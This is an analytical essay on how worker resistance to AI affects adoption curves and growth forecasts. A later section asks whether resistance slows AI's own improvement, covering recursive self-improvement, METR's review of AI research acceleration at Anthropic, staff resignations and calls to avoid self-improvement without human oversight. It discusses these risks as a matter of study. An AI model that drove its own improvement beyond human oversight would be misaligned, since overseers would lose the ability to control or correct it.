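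Requiring employees to sign off on AI's work may give those who remain more influence, at least for a while. Suppose a job takes ten hours by hand, so one person completes four in a 40-hour week. If she deliberately takes two extra hours on each, she completes 3.3, and output falls by 17 percent. Now suppose an agent does the job and she spends two hours checking it, so she completes 20 a week. If she again takes two extra hours on each, she completes ten, and output falls by half. The proportional loss is three times as large because checking is now the weak link, the task that still runs at the old speed and limits the rest.

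A firm needs far fewer people to check agents' work than it once needed to do the work, so it can afford to pay the checkers well or replace the ones who stall. Better agents also need less checking. If agents checked each other, the firm wouldn't need employees to do it at all, but poor verification was one of the main reasons that teams of agents failed in the 2025 tests.

Legal responsibility does not shrink automatically as agents improve. Qian and Yu argue that when an agent acts on a worker's encoded experience, nobody can fully account for the result, because the worker supplied the knowledge, a developer built the system, a company deployed it and someone else used it. A draft Chinese regulation on digital humans (artificial characters that imitate people) would assign duties to technology providers, service providers, users and platforms. Rules like these let a company take on much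 of the responsibility without any particular employee's agreement.

Where the law requires a licensed professional to approve the work, an AI-first firm needs one too. It can hire someone who knows from the start that the job is to approve AI's work, whereas an established firm may have to ask an expert to approve the system that is replacing her colleagues. Professionals at both kinds of firm could lose their licences over a bad approval, so some would still refuse to sign even if their jobs were guaranteed.

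## How should resistance enter forecasts of economic growth?

Forecasts of AI's effect on growth rarely include employee resistance as a separate term. If they account for it at all, they usually do so through a general assumption about how fast firms adopt new technology. Some of those assumptions come from experiments in which nearly everyone used the tool, and others from past technologies that workers also resisted. The same correction for resistance would therefore be too small for forecasts based on the experiments and too large for those based on past technologies, which already reflect some resistance.

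### Forecasts built up from tasks

In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), the economist Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would raise total factor productivity, or output for a given amount of labour and capital, by no more than 0.66 percent over ten years. He used a version of Hulten's theorem, under which the economy-wide gain is the share of tasks affected multiplied by the average cost saving on them. As the critique *Contra Acemoglu on AI* explains, he assumed that about 20 percent of tasks were exposed to AI and that using it would be cost-effective for 23 percent of those, or 4.6 percent of all tasks. His result implies an average cost saving of about 14 percent on those tasks. The estimate is now mostly of historical interest, since AI can do far more than it could when he made it, but forecasters still use the method. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative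 AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) also multiplies the share of economic activity affected by the savings from adopting AI.

*AI Economics* (2026) breaks the calculation into four numbers: the share of work AI can do, the share of that work where AI is cost-effective, labour's share of income (about 0.65) and the fraction of task time saved. None of them measures whether workers use the tool or what they do with the saved time. *AI Economics* traces Acemoglu's figure for time saved to controlled lab experiments, where participants generally use the tool they are given and have no manager to hide the saved time from. Forecasters who use such figures should multiply by the full cooperation rate and by pass-through. For illustration, if workers cooperated on 80 percent of tasks and 70 percent of the saved time became output, Acemoglu's 0.66 percent would fall to 0.37 percent.

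Growth forecasts depend more on other inputs than on the cooperation rate. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) compares two estimates of AI's contribution to annual productivity growth. Acemoglu's estimate is less than 0.1 percentage points. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, who questioned some of his inputs, arrived at 0.7 points, which is at least seven times as much. Raising the cooperation rate from 60 to 95 percent, the range that the surveys roughly support, changes the result by a factor of only 1.6.

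Forecasters disagree more about what AI will do to the economy than about what it will be able to do. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* collected predictions from economists, AI company employees, policy researchers, highly accurate forecasters and the public. The median respondent in every group expected annual US growth of 2.5 percent, compared with standard forecasts of 1.7 to 2.0 percent. Even if AI came to surpass people at many cognitive and physical tasks, experts expected growth of only about 4 percent. Economists gave such rapid progress a 14 percent chance, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study. Resistance is one of many possible reasons to expect so little growth from such capable AI.

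### The lesson from the personal computer

Other forecasters start from how an earlier technology spread. In July 2026 Elsie Peng, an economist at Goldman Sachs, estimated how long investment in information and communications technology (ICT) took to raise productivity in US industries. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman economist offers a reality check on AI adoption*, reports that the effect was slightly negative for four years, became statistically significant only after eight, and peaked at about 0.6 percentage points in year twelve. Counting from the launch of ChatGPT in 2022, Lichtenberg estimates that productivity gains from AI would arrive in 2030 at the earliest and peak around 2034.

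The 0.6 points is the effect of raising ICT's share of the capital stock by one percentage point, as Zhao (2026) explains in *The Time Lag from Innovation to a Productivity Boom*, a detailed account of the note in Chinese. It is not a forecast for the whole economy. The dates are also imprecise, because Peng counts years from the investment rather than the product launch, and spending on AI has grown enormously since 2022. If we count from the product launch instead, US productivity took about 15 years to speed up after the personal computer arrived in 1981, and the same lag would put the AI boom at around 2037.

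Peng attributes the delay in gains from information and communications technology (ICT) to expensive chips and telecoms equipment, to applications such as the internet that were worth little until many people used them, and to the need to reorganise firms. Each dollar of ICT hardware required at least $1.70 of other investment. About two thirds of that went into software and databases and the rest into reorganising labour, where employees have the most opportunity to obstruct. AI is getting cheaper faster than computers did, and a firm can benefit from it before its customers or competitors adopt it, so the gains could come sooner this time. But firms' spending on reorganisation seems to be growing more slowly than it did when they adopted ICT.

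Lichtenberg argues that resistance may make even Peng's timeline optimistic. He cites the Writer and WalkMe surveys and The Economist's report that AI use had dipped, but both company surveys counted a lot of behaviour that isn't resistance, and other data show use still rising. He adds that resistance in the two surveys was highest in the industries Peng expects to gain first, such as finance and professional services. But the surveys covered knowledge and office workers, so they are weak evidence on whether people in other industries resist less.

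Better surveys would not settle the question by themselves, because workers resisted earlier technologies as well. Peng's estimate describes American industries in the 1980s and 1990s, when some clerks and managers presumably disliked and avoided computers. The eight and the twelve years already include any delay they caused, so adding all of today's resistance would count part of it twice. Resistance is a reason to lengthen the timeline only if workers resist AI more than they resisted computers, and by more than AI's falling cost offsets. Lichtenberg has no evidence on that difference, so his conclusion is possible but unsupported.

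Goldman Sachs has faced the risk of double-counting before. *Goldman Lifts US, Global Long-Term Growth Forecasts on AI Boost* (Advisor Perspectives, 2023) reports that the bank expected AI to add 0.1 percentage points to US growth in 2027 and 0.4 in 2034, with the gains coming slowly because companies would need time to adopt it. The forecast would therefore already have allowed for some reluctance among staff. Goldman Sachs (2023) also noted in slides that ICT investment had driven recent productivity growth and "could be double-counted".

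Weak productivity figures are not good evidence of resistance either. *The Productivity J-Curve* uses a model to show that official statistics understate output and productivity in the early years of a major technology, when firms make investments that statisticians don't record, and overstate productivity later, when those investments pay off. Semafor's *AI spending likely higher than suggested, analysts say* reports that Goldman's economists see this happening with AI, because firms usually book the cost of reorganising work as an expense. According to Zhao, an Atlanta Fed survey implies about $280 billion of such unrecorded AI spending in 2026.

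### How fast will AI spread?

Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect slow diffusion, divide it into four stages, each with its own speed limit. Developers build a capability, they turn it into a product, people learn to use it, and organisations and laws adapt. In AI as Normal Technology they stress that "deployment is not diffusion", since a company can offer a new model to hundreds of millions of people in a day without many of them using it. Almost a year after OpenAI added "thinking" models to ChatGPT, fewer than 1 percent of users chose one on any given day.

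The release of GPT-5 in 2025 is evidence for the other side. It picks the kind of model automatically, and the use of thinking models rose dramatically because users no longer had to change their habits to get them. Something similar could happen with agents that work inside the software people already have open.

Some forecasters expect much faster change than either Goldman or Narayanan and Kapoor. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) forecasts growth of at least 30 percent a year by 2040, on the grounds that automation will come earlier than most economists are willing to imagine. AI researchers disagree about deployment even when they agree about capability. In a survey described by Sarma and colleagues, the median date was 2047 for machines outperforming people at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour. The wording of such questions can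 shift answers by 10 to 15 years, far too little to explain a 69-year gap.

Data on countries suggest that the usefulness of AI explains much of where it spreads. *The Jagged Global Economy* (2026) estimated how much of each country's work AI could affect and compared this exposure with records of AI use. Exposure alone accounted for 77 percent of the variation between countries in the use of Claude, 81 percent for ChatGPT and 61 percent for a broader measure from Microsoft. Differences between countries in worker resistance can therefore explain only a limited part of the variation. But the comparison would not detect resistance that was about equal everywhere. Countries with more exposure also tend to be richer and better connected, which could explain some of their higher use.

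A forecaster is better off running the slow and fast views as separate scenarios, each adjusted for resistance, than averaging them. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that each view has its own causal account, and that if they are wrong, they are more likely to be completely wrong than slightly wrong.

### Three places in the adoption curve

Technologies often spread along an S-shaped curve, slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as few potential users remain. A standard formula is

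a(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − m)))

where a(t) is the share of suitable tasks on which people use AI in year t, K is the ceiling, r is the speed, and m is the year in which use reaches half the ceiling. Resistance can affect each of these.

Workers who never use AI for certain tasks lower the ceiling on adoption. They may object on principle, or their union may have won a rule that a person must do the work. Workers reduce the speed of adoption when they hide their use of AI, adopt it only for show, or withhold know-how. A dispute that stops a project until it is settled, as Meta's did, delays the midpoint.

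If adoption follows a logistic curve with speed r, it takes 4.39/r years to rise from 10 to 90 percent of its ceiling. That is 7.3 years when r is 0.6 and 9.8 years when r is 0.45, so cutting the speed by a quarter adds about two and a half years.

The table shows the formula's results for invented values. Without extra resistance, the ceiling is 80 percent, the speed is 0.6 and the midpoint is 2030, so people use AI for 6.7 percent of suitable tasks in 2026. The other rows start from the same 6.7 percent because future resistance can't change how much people use AI today. A slower speed therefore also delays the midpoint to 2031.

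| Case | 2030 | 2035 | 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra resistance | 40% | 76% | 80% |
| Ceiling of 72% instead of 80% | 38% | 69% | 72% |
| Speed of 0.45 instead of 0.6 | 28% | 67% | 78% |
| One-year pause, then as before | 28% | 73% | 80% |

A lower ceiling reduces use by only 2 points in 2030, less than the usual difference between two surveys, but the loss is permanent. The slower speed and the pause each reduce use by 12 points in 2030 and by very little in 2040, so nobody could tell them apart from the 2030 figure alone. Forecasts for the next few years should therefore focus on speed and delay, while forecasts of how much AI will eventually change the economy depend more on the ceiling. The ceiling may not stay fixed for long, though, as people who refuse AI retire, change their minds or lose business to firms that use it.

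### Why a few holdouts cost more as AI improves

The adoption curve treats every task as equally replaceable, but many jobs need all of their tasks done. Suppose a job consists of ten tasks that each take the same time. If AI makes every task ten times faster, output rises tenfold. If one task still runs at the old speed, the job takes 0.9/10 + 0.1 = 0.19 of the original time, so output rises to only 5.3 times its old level. If five tasks stay at the old speed, it rises to 1.8 times. The overall speedup is the harmonic mean of the task speedups, so the slowest tasks weigh most heavily.

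The next table shows the economic loss when workers keep AI away from 10 percent of tasks, at different levels of AI ability. The numbers are again illustrative.

| Speed-up on tasks using AI | Output if all tasks use AI | Output if 10% hold out | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 1.5 | 1.4 | 5% |
| 2 times | 2 | 1.8 | 9% |
| 10 times | 10 | 5.3 | 47% |
| 100 times | 100 | 9.2 | 91% |

The same amount of resistance lowers output by 5 percent of its potential when AI is a modest help and by nearly half when AI is ten times faster than a person. For now, technical limits make this effect much smaller. If AI could not speed up half of all tasks, and workers then kept it out of another tenth of all tasks, output at a tenfold speed-up would fall from 1.8 to 1.6 times its original level, a loss of 14 percent.

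Jones and Tonetti build a model of the whole economy on this idea of weak links. Its most important parameter is the elasticity of substitution between tasks, which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. The harmonic mean corresponds to an elasticity of 0.5. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3, which makes weak links limit output more. With that value, the tenfold example with one task in ten held out gives 2.6 times the output instead of 5.3 times.

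In their model, if AI did a share s of the economy's work with infinite productivity and nothing else changed, output would rise by a factor of (1/(1 − s))^(0.3/0.7). Software makes up about 2 percent of the US economy, so automating it completely would add less than 1 percent to output. Automating half of all labour, which accounts for a third of GDP, would add 18 percent. These figures leave out anything the freed workers would produce elsewhere. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) quotes Jones's favourite comparison, that a desktop computer is roughly 100 million times as powerful as the best machines of the early 1970s, but its users are not 100 million times as productive.

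Their forecasts run from very slow to explosive. If AI continues past patterns of automation, US growth reaches only 2.5 percent by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13 percent above the existing trend. If all machines improve as fast as computers have, growth exceeds 6 percent by 2030 and nears 10 percent by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. Whether a few percent of tasks can never be automated therefore makes almost no difference for 75 years in the slow case, but determines whether growth explodes in the fast one. Jones's *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) concludes more generally that large gains have to wait until the vast majority of weak links are gone.

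This model doesn't treat employee resistance separately. Firms automate a task as soon as a machine can do it as cheaply as a worker. But Jones and Tonetti fit the model to estimates of when American industries actually automated their tasks, so their numbers already reflect the effects of past resistance, as Peng's do. Those estimates came from ChatGPT, and they call the measurement "heroic".

Resistance is a less persistent weak link than the arithmetic suggests, for three reasons. First, refusal at one firm does not hold up the economy if another firm, perhaps an AI-first one, makes the same product. Second, employers have more reason to pay for cooperation when the resisted task takes up much of the remaining working time. That share is 53 percent in the tenfold example, whereas Sialkot's cutters accounted for less than 1 percent of costs. Third, innovators would have a strong incentive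 to work on whatever was slowing everyone down. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, criticises Jones and Tonetti for leaving out this incentive and the possibility of "digital workers" who could take over the tasks now limited by the slow growth of human labour.

These ways around resistance work least well where every firm depends on the same scarce group, such as licensed professionals who must approve the work. Forecasters should treat refusal by such a group as a weak link, and ordinary reluctance in competitive industries as a delay.

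### Saved time that never becomes output

The adoption curve does not include pass-through, the share of saved time that becomes output. Forecasters should therefore calculate the gain from adoption first and then multiply it by pass-through.

The right pass-through from time savings to output depends on whose output is being forecast. If a consultant uses the hours she saved on one contract to take on a second, the second contract adds to GDP but does nothing for her first client, so pass-through should be higher for GDP than for a single firm.

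Pass-through can be low even without resistance. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that in law and scientific research, competition turns productivity gains into arms races that produce little of value for society. Lawyers on both sides of a case could use AI enthusiastically and openly and still leave their clients no better off.

Large gains in a few areas can also have a tiny effect on the whole economy, even if pass-through is perfect. Fortune (2026) reported in March that Goldman Sachs had found gains of about 30 percent in two areas of work but no meaningful effect on economy-wide productivity. If one of those areas made up 2 percent of the economy, as software does, a 30 percent gain there would add only about 0.6 percent to output. The national figures could therefore have barely moved even if nobody was hiding anything.

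### Choosing the numbers

How much resistance to add depends on what the forecast rests on.

| The forecast rests on | Resistance it already contains | What to add |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments on tasks | Almost none | The full cooperation rate and pass-through |
| Past technologies | Ordinary resistance | Only the difference between AI and those technologies |
| AI's own adoption so far | Today's resistance to AI | Only the change expected from now on |

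Most ten-year growth forecasts are based on past technologies. The ranges below are reasonable adjustments to these forecasts for the extra resistance that AI may provoke. They are judgements, because nobody has measured resistance to AI and resistance to computers in the same way.

| Parameter | Behaviour | Central adjustment | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling (K) | Refusing AI for good | × 0.97 | × 0.90 to 1.00 |
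| Speed (r) | Hiding use, adopting for show, withholding know-how | × 0.95 | × 0.75 to 1.05 |
| Midpoint (m) | Disputes that stop projects | No delay | 0 to 1 year |
| Pass-through | Keeping the saved time | × 0.95 | × 0.80 to 1.00 |

The adjustment to the ceiling is based on an estimate that 2 to 6 percent of workers with access avoid AI because they fear for their jobs. It excludes habit and distrust of new tools, since earlier technologies faced those too. The range for speed extends above 1 because fear can also push people to learn AI, and because many workers started using it before their employers adopted it. The best guess for the midpoint is no delay, because a dispute at one company rarely stops the others.

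Suppose a forecaster expects AI to raise output by 10 percent when use reaches the 80 percent ceiling in the earlier example, and gains are proportional to use. Without extra resistance, AI adds an average of 0.97 percentage points a year to growth between 2026 and 2035. With the central adjustments, it adds 0.88. If all four parameters took the worst values in their ranges, which is unlikely, it would add 0.56. The example leaves out weak links, so it understates the loss from resistance if AI makes most tasks many times faster.

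Adoption data can already narrow the range for speed. In Gallup's surveys, the share of US employees who use AI at least a few times a week rose from 28 percent in February 2026 to 32 percent in August. With a ceiling of 80 percent, that implies a speed of about 0.43 a year. Gallup's rounding alone means the true value could be anywhere from 0.32 to 0.53, and the figures count workers, not tasks. Still, a forecaster who assumed 0.6 for regular use should probably lower it. She should not lower it again for resistance, because Gallup's figures already include the people who refused to use AI in 2026.

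Usage data can also mislead. According to the Financial Times, as cited by Semafor, Amazon staff have used the company's in-house AI agent for unnecessary tasks to raise their usage scores. Records from AI providers, like those used in *The Jagged Global Economy*, include workers who hide their use from an employer, but they also include personal uses such as planning holidays. Surveys that ask the same question every quarter are better for tracking how fast use is growing, as long as readers don't treat the level of use they report as exact.

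The most useful evidence of a ceiling on AI use would be a yearly survey asking people who have a suitable AI tool but never use it why they don't. If the share who cite fear for their jobs stayed at 2 to 6 percent while other people's use rose, that would be a sign of a real ceiling. An employer could learn more by offering randomly chosen teams a credible job guarantee and seeing whether they used AI more than the other teams.

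Pass-through is hardest to measure because it requires linking records of AI use to what firms produce. The first signs should come from information, professional services, insurance and finance, which Peng considers most likely to show early gains. Their productivity was already growing faster than elsewhere, so forecasters should look for growth above these industries' own past rates. Official industry figures come out late, and it may take several years to tell whether workers are keeping much of the time that AI saves.

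## Does resistance slow AI's own improvement or only its spread?

AI's improvement depends on a few companies whose staff use AI more heavily than almost anyone else. Workers who avoid AI at an insurer or a law firm can therefore delay an economic takeoff without directly slowing a capability takeoff. They could still slow a capability takeoff indirectly by reducing the money or data available to AI companies.

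### How AI speeds up AI research

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, describe a feedback loop in which better algorithms let the same chips produce more capable AI, which then helps researchers find still better algorithms. Progress becomes self-sustaining if it keeps speeding up even when the number of researchers and chips stays fixed.

Whether that happens depends on whether the product of three quantities exceeds 1. The first is how much algorithms improve when research effort grows. Cunningham and colleagues put it at 1, because effort and algorithmic efficiency have both roughly tripled each year. The second is how much capability rises with better algorithms, which they put at 6.5 on a scale derived from the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks. The third, and the hardest to measure, is how much research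 effort rises as AI becomes more capable. Given the first two estimates, a one-point rise in the index would have to make AI research at least 15 percent more productive (1 ÷ 6.5).

Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate 9 percent since the launch of coding agents, which makes the product about 0.6. A 1 percent improvement in algorithms would lead to another 0.6 percent, then about 0.3 percent, and so on, for a total of about 2.4 percent. The loop would more than double the value of each discovery, but each round would be smaller than the last. The researchers stress that their inputs are uncertain and that the 9 percent has been rising, so they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration soon.

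The people who run this loop show little sign of resisting AI. Anthropic reported that its contributors merge about eight times as much code per day as they did before AI. Lines of code are a poor measure of research, but Thomas Kwa argues in METR's *Notes* (2026) that, under standard economic assumptions, the figure implies that coding agents have more than doubled individual researchers' productivity. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power devoted to internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months (quoted by Cunningham and colleagues). A few researchers may still refuse to use AI, but these figures would be impossible if many did.

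### Is the loop already speeding up?

Between August and October 2026, METR staff spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. They estimated that benchmark scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, and guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the acceleration, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The estimate fell to 1.4 times when they included models from other developers. Outsiders can't check the main result because Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

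nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024 on the forum LessWrong, that the pace of improvement in OpenAI's models similarly doubled in 2024, when reasoning models arrived and coding agents were too weak to help much. Another possible explanation is that Anthropic had the same gain a year later.

OpenAI has since released its record of pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text before later stages of training refine it, in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) calculates that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. *gw's Shortform* (2026), by the LessWrong user gw, attributes the acceleration to two years of ordinary human research producing results at once, followed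 by larger training runs on computing power that OpenAI already had. The broader capability indices show no such break in trend, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). Loss also doesn't measure what models learn after pretraining. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149.

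*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tests more directly whether AI can choose good experiments. Models designed experiments for eight open-ended research tasks and interpreted the results, while a fixed coding agent ran the experiments on a single chip for up to 40 hours. Twenty-four human experts attempted the tasks with the same coding agent and limits. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, needed 2.3 times less computing time than the best expert on each task to reach the same score, at about a thirtieth of the cost. That advantage has doubled about every three months since December 2025. But the models' final scores, ignoring computing time, have doubled only every 14.6 months, without accelerating. The tasks also had quick feedback, which much real research lacks.

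Together these results make it likely that AI is speeding up AI research, though by how much is uncertain. None of them depends on AI use in ordinary offices. If every insurance clerk stopped using AI tomorrow, AI labs could still run the same experiments on the same chips next week.

### Less revenue, less computing power

AI companies buy chips with revenue, or with money from investors who expect revenue. Cunningham and colleagues model this as a further loop, in which more capable AI earns more, and the earnings pay for computing power and data that make AI more capable. Workers who avoid AI weaken this loop because each improvement then brings in less revenue. The researchers leave the loop out of their main calculation, partly because such loops work more slowly.

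Because computing power grows so fast, a delay leaves a developer with much less of it. If available computing power grows 2.5-fold a year, a six-month delay reduces what the developer has at any given date by a factor of about 1.6 (the square root of 2.5). At 3.3-fold a year, an estimate for AI chips that Cunningham and colleagues cite, the factor is 1.8.

Resistance would probably set AI companies back by much less than six months. In the earlier example with a cooperation rate of 80 percent, workers used AI for a fifth fewer tasks than they would have with full cooperation. If revenue and computing power were also a fifth lower, and computing power still grew 2.5-fold a year, AI companies would be about three months behind. The delay would not grow unless resistance increased. It would probably be shorter than three months, because employers that pay for AI per employee also pay for accounts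 that nobody uses.

Investors soften the effect further. Cunningham and colleagues note that outside investment, more than revenue, pays for most of what AI companies spend. According to Fortune's report on Anthropic's November 2026 securities filing, the company had $17 billion in revenue in the third quarter and had committed to about $895 billion in future spending, mostly on computing. Those commitments equal about 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate, so office workers' reluctance this year will hardly affect what Anthropic has already agreed to buy.

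The same filing contains evidence for the other side. Anthropic's operating loss for the quarter was only $567 million, so customers covered about 97 percent of its operating costs. That makes it more dependent on sales than a company funded mainly by investors. Investors could also withdraw far more money than the lost sales were worth if they took slow adoption as a sign that the revenue would never come. They had little reason to think so in late 2026, when Anthropic's quarterly revenue was 12 times what it had been a year earlier.

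### Office know-how and the data AI learns from

Better data has been a major source of AI progress. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained models using public datasets and model designs from different years. Between 2019 and 2025, better data cut the computing power needed for a given score 12-fold, and better designs cut it 3.7-fold. They used only small models and fairly easy tests, so the ratio may differ for the largest models. Because the data came from public collections, not recordings of people at work, office workers could not have prevented these gains by withholding what they know.

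Recordings like those Meta collected could teach agents to use office software and handle unusual cases. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad ones, which raise output across the economy. Whether withholding recordings slows the research loop depends on which kind of capability they would build. AI research needs AI that can write code, run experiments and judge the results, and staff at AI labs produce examples of all this every day. An insurance clerk who keeps her rules for unusual claims to herself is mostly withholding broad capability.

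Cunningham and colleagues think a purely narrow acceleration is possible, in which algorithms improve ever faster but output does not accelerate, mainly because AI may improve fastest on tasks whose results are easy to check, such as optimising code. Employees who withhold their know-how would make this outcome somewhat more likely by depriving AI of examples from other kinds of work. But progress on narrow tasks may eventually spread to broader ones. AI companies can also pay outside experts for demonstrations, so employees' refusals would probably raise the price of such data more than they reduced the supply.

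### When the researchers themselves object

METR found that AI could not yet contribute highly significantly to the most important parts of model training without human help. The AI laboratories' own staff are therefore the one workforce whose resistance would directly affect AI's own improvement.

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, warning that AI could cause human extinction, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter. By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit. On 8 October Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, urged safety-minded staff to leave the leading AI companies.

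These departures differ from most of the resistance in earlier sections, because guaranteeing employees' jobs, pay or standing would not remove their objections. How much they slow research depends on who leaves. Robinson's job was to report on risks, so his departure may have weakened OpenAI's checks more than its research. If Bengio's advice mainly persuaded safety staff, the laboratories could move just as fast with fewer people to object.

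Leading AI laboratories can easily replace lost headcount. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that their staff has grown two- to threefold a year. At the lower rate, a laboratory that lost 5 percent of its people would recover in about four weeks of normal hiring. Researchers who know which experiments are worth running are much harder to replace. *TasteVal* suggests that AI can increasingly do part of that job, but Jaffe and Sherburn gave the models their research problems and did not test whether they could choose good ones. Losing many leading researchers would therefore slow a laboratory today, but would probably slow it less each year.

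Refusal inside a laboratory would matter most if the loop were close to sustaining itself. Suppose the productivity gain per index point had risen to 16 percent, just above the threshold, making the product 1.04. If staff then refused to use AI for a tenth of the research it helps with, the gain would fall to 14.4 percent and the product to 0.94, too low for the acceleration to sustain itself. But if the gain kept rising as models improved, the refusal would only delay self-sustaining acceleration.

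Laboratory leaders could slow AI's self-improvement more than scattered resignations could. Pachocki has proposed that laboratories adopt common limits on capability. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, agrees that they must avoid self-improvement without human oversight, but doubts that loss is the right measure of capability. Staff who threaten to leave may make such limits more likely, but management would set them.

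### What takeoff models assume about workplaces

Most models of takeoff contain little or no delay between what AI can do and what workplaces do with it. Tom Davidson's compute-centric framework (2023) measures takeoff as the time between AI that could readily do 20 percent of cognitive tasks and AI that could do all of them. "Readily" means that using AI for the task would be profitable after less than a year of engineering and reorganisation. This allows for a delay of up to a year per task, but offices that choose not to use the AI don't lengthen takeoff by this measure.

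GATE, a 2025 model from the research group Epoch AI, links computing power, automation and economic growth. It includes the costs of expanding investment quickly, but its basic version has no separate delay for workplaces that are slow to adopt a working system. AI 2027, a 2025 scenario from the AI Futures Project, follows a fictional company that uses its strongest systems for its own research before selling them. The group's later AI Futures Model calculates how fast AI takes over coding and then research judgement, but does not model adoption in offices.

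| Model | What drives the takeoff | Delay before workplaces adopt AI | How office resistance could matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson's framework | Computing power, better algorithms and automation of research | Up to a year per task, inside the definition | Less investment in AI |
| GATE | Investment in computing power and automation | None in the basic version | Less investment in AI |
| AI 2027 and the AI Futures Model | AI research inside laboratories | None | Less computing power than the model assumes |
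| Cunningham and colleagues | Algorithms, with optional revenue and data loops | None as a fixed period | Less revenue from each improvement |

The omission is reasonable if the takeoff happens in software. Jaffe and Sherburn describe a "software-only intelligence explosion", in which AI keeps improving its own software with a fixed stock of chips. Office workers can't slow that by reducing future chip purchases, because the laboratories already have the chips they need.

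A takeoff that needs new chip factories, data centres and power stations is more exposed to employee resistance. Cunningham and colleagues expect that electricity, capital or the growth of the wider economy may limit computing power, so slower AI adoption could leave less money for building. Such a takeoff would also depend on many more groups of workers. Construction workers gain jobs from new data centres and have little reason to object, but staff at a chip factory that brings in robots might.

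New evidence about AI research can change a forecast far more than resistance would. When Jaffe and Sherburn put the *TasteVal* results into the AI Futures Model, its median date for superintelligence moved about 19 months earlier, from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call the substitution naive because it assumes that the recent trend continues and that their tasks represent real research. By comparison, losing a fifth of revenue would cause a delay of about three months.

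In AI as Normal Technology, by contrast, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that self-improvement won't lead to superintelligence, because the main obstacles to building and deploying powerful AI lie outside the systems and better technical design can't remove them. Their argument is more convincing for deployment, which depends on laws and organisations, than for research that a laboratory can do on its own computers.

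### Why GDP would be a late signal

Resistance could widen the gap between what AI can do and its measured effect on the economy, so weak GDP growth would be poor evidence that takeoff had not begun. As an invented example, suppose that AI could raise output by 2 percent in 2027 if everyone used it fully, and that this potential doubles every year, to 16 percent in 2030. If workplaces realise each year's potential two years late, AI would add 4 percent to output in 2030, up from 2 percent in 2029. Those extra 2 points of growth would probably be clear in the statistics, but with full use AI could by then be adding 16 percent.

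If resistance lengthened the delay by six months, the extra 2 points of growth would appear in mid-2031, when the potential had reached about 23 percent. At the end of 2030, the gap between potential and actual output would be 13 points instead of 12. In this example, fast progress and ordinary delay cause most of the gap, while resistance slightly widens it and slightly lengthens the wait.

If the acceleration were narrow, GDP would be an even later signal, because output might barely respond even if no office workers resisted AI. Sarma and colleagues recommend watching how much AI speeds up AI research, which they call the leading indicator of rapid capability gains. They suggest that planners revise their assumptions about long timelines if AI substantially automates more than half of that research.

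Outsiders currently depend on the laboratories for that information, which national statistics would not reveal. In a public report in August 2026, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) puts the central estimate in the private version of that report at just below two. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considered it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the company's own early-warning threshold by July.

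A wider gap would also be less likely to last, because there would be more to gain from bypassing workers who resist. Sialkot's football makers ignored a die that saved them about 1 percent of costs. In the example above, the unrealised gain in 2030 is worth 13 percent of output, which would justify far more effort to pay staff for their cooperation, hire others or start AI-first firms. AI companies could also sell finished work instead of tools, competing directly with the offices that won't use them.

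The gap would probably close first in fields such as software and online services, where a new firm can sell without a licence. Productivity there could rise well before GDP growth does, because these fields are a small part of the economy and the rest could take years to follow.
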